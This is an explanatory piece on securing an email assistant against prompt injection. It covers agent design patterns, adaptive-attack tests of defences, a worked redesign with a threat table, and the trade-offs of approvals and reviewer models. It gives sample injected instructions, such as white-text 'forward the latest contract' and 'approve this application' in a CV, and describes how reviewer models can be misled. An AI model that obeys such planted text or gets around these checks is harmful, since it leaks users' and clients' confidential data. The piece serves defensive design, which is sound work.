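| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes the answer | Influence the first step |

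The last column matters when a team matches a pattern to a threat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list map-reduce as suitable for screening CVs, and it would stop one applicant's hidden instruction from affecting another applicant's score. But an applicant who hides "approve this application" in a CV wants only to change the verdict on that CV, which map-reduce still allows.

A fixed plan can also be less restrictive than it looks. In one case study, an assistant organises a user's files with two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker can't add a third command, but may get the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

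Email suits these patterns better than some other jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a stranger's message should hardly ever determine which actions an email assistant takes, so planning in advance would make it only slightly less useful. The plan must still allow for a request like "tell my regular collaborators I'm on holiday", where the assistant doesn't know the recipients at the start. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more of its usefulness, because it can no longer look at the results and decide whether they answer the question.

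### Tests and products in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents on five models. The attacker can't see inside the agent and doesn't know which defence it uses. It plants a text, learns whether the attack succeeded, and has a language model improve the text, within a small budget. Most of the ten defences were either insecure against even this modest attacker or made the agent noticeably less useful.

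Five of the defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The adaptive attacker had some success against four of them. PIGuard, a detector, had blocked every fixed attack but missed 28% of the adaptive ones. The attacker had no success against the fifth, Progent, which restricts the agent's use of tools. Ma and colleagues found that some other defences of Progent's kind also gave real protection. These results are encouraging for design changes, though an attacker with more money or inside knowledge might do better.

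Commercial products have been slow to adopt such designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared academic proposals with five commercial agents and found that the products largely lacked the features that the academic designs were meant to provide, such as rules that software enforces every time without constantly interrupting the user. The products mostly asked the user for approval. Often the only alternative was to have a language model review the agent's actions, and users had little or no control over that reviewer.

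### The email assistant, redesigned

The email firm wrote the code around its model, so it can rearrange that code. Its team makes five changes:

1. The service credential goes. When an employee makes a request, the firm's sign-in service issues a temporary key that opens only that employee's mailbox and expires after 15 minutes.
2. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It chooses the steps and writes any web search before a model reads outside text.
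3. A separate reading model handles mail, files and web pages. It can't send messages or open web addresses. The firm's code removes invisible characters from its answers and displays them without images or clickable links.
4. Before a file leaves the firm, ordinary code checks that the recipient belongs to the client named in the file's record.
5. The employee approves any message that contains a file or text from the reading model, on a screen that shows the recipient, the client and the contents. Files then wait ten minutes before they leave.

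The team now goes back to the four threats it started with:

| Threat | After the redesign | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked service credential | A stolen key opens one mailbox for at most 15 minutes | Someone could take over the sign-in service |
| Hostile email | The model that reads it can't send anything | False claims in a summary; extra information in a draft reply that the employee approves |
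| Wrong attachment | Code catches a file going to the wrong client | The right client receives the wrong file, such as a draft with internal pricing |
| Optimised attack | The attacker gains control only of the reading model | The same as for the hostile email |

Under the new design, an email containing "forward the latest contract" in white text can at worst produce a strange summary or a bad draft. The same limits apply to an optimised string of characters, however well it controls the model. The firm therefore needs no separate defence against skilled attackers who work by manipulating the model.

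The draft reply is the weakest point. To answer a stranger's question, the reading model may need both the stranger's email and the firm's files, so a hidden instruction could make it add a confidential price to an otherwise sensible reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Removing those characters prevents this, but a secret could still appear in plain words halfway down a long message.

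The redesign also creates assets that weren't in the first threat model. The code now checks the client list to determine where files may go, so a thief might write as Harris and ask an employee to update her address. If the employee did, the code would approve the wrong recipient every time. The firm should confirm such changes by phoning a number it already has. The sign-in service is also more valuable now, since whoever controls it can issue keys for every mailbox.

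Staff may work around the new restrictions. An employee who finds the assistant too slow might paste a client's email into a personal chatbot, where none of the five changes applies. To find out what might lead staff to do this, the team can ask them after a month which requests the assistant now handles badly.

To reduce approval fatigue, the team has the assistant ask for approval only when a message contains a file or text from the reading model. A prompt for every request would mean ten a day for each employee. If 150,000 messages a year need approval, each of the 500 employees would see an average of 1.2 prompts a day over 250 working days (150,000 ÷ 125,000). A message such as "tell Harris I'll be ten minutes late" needs no approval, because the employee supplied everything in it.

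### What the limits cost

The redesigned assistant is less useful for vague requests. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. "Pay Acme £50" gives the action and its details, "pay the bill in this email" leaves out the details, and "do what this email asks" leaves out the action as well. Attacks succeeded much more often on the vaguest tasks, which are also the ones a planning model can't plan without reading the email.

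People like to delegate this kind of work, so losing it matters. The assistant can still list what the email asks for and let the employee choose. That adds a step, but the employee, rather than whoever wrote the email, decides what happens.

Some tasks have no convenient moment for a person to step in. Meta expects background processes, for instance, to be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, because approval would disrupt them or do little good. If the firm wanted an assistant to answer mail overnight, it would have to limit the assistant to a few standard replies or accept more risk.

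Splitting the work between two models also takes time. Based on GPT-4 response times of one to two seconds, Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds, which may be longer than a customer on a support chat will wait. But the emails don't depend on each other, so a system could read all ten at the same time, and the only added cost would be computing.

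Tallam and Miller suggest combining several texts into one prompt to save money. The firm should avoid doing this with emails from strangers, since a hostile email could then influence how the model reads the others. Their other suggestions, reusing plans for common requests and using ordinary code to extract data from texts with a fixed format, are safer. They say these two measures together halved delay and cost in the best case, but they ran the tests themselves and give no details.

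Engineering is likely to be the largest cost for big companies. In CaMeL, each tool needs its own policy about which data it may use, and Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a purpose-built language. The email firm has only a few tools, so it could write and test its policies much more easily.

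These designs also need someone who controls the code. Willison notes that they don't help people who connect ready-made tools to an agent. Those users' only defence is to avoid combining the three dangerous capabilities, but they may not know which tools have them. Willison describes one GitHub tool that provided all three by itself.

### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

The supplier's next model might resist hostile emails well enough that employees no longer need to approve every outside message. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of one kind of attack. If each of the firm's 200 hostile emails a year had that chance of success, instead of the 1% the team assumed, the expected loss would fall from £100,000 to £5,000 (200 × 0.0005 × £50,000). The approvals would then save about £55,000 a year and cost £100,000, so the firm would be right to drop them.

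Suppliers are already loosening controls. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several Claude Code plans, which Willison takes as a sign that Anthropic is very confident in it. In this mode a language model, not the user, decides whether to approve the agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that Anthropic introduced the mode partly to reduce approval fatigue, which doesn't affect a model. But text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model supervising it.

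The 0.05% figure would be a poor basis for the firm's decision because it comes from the supplier's own test, which covered direct attacks rather than attacks that arrive by email. Attackers will also have better models.

A better model would also help with some ordinary mistakes, for example by asking which Harris the employee meant. It would not help with a stolen service credential, so the firm should introduce the temporary keys whatever model its supplier releases next.

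The approval step is easier to remove later. The firm could stop requiring approval for one type of message at a time, once testers who know the design and can keep revising their emails have failed to get confidential text into a draft. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
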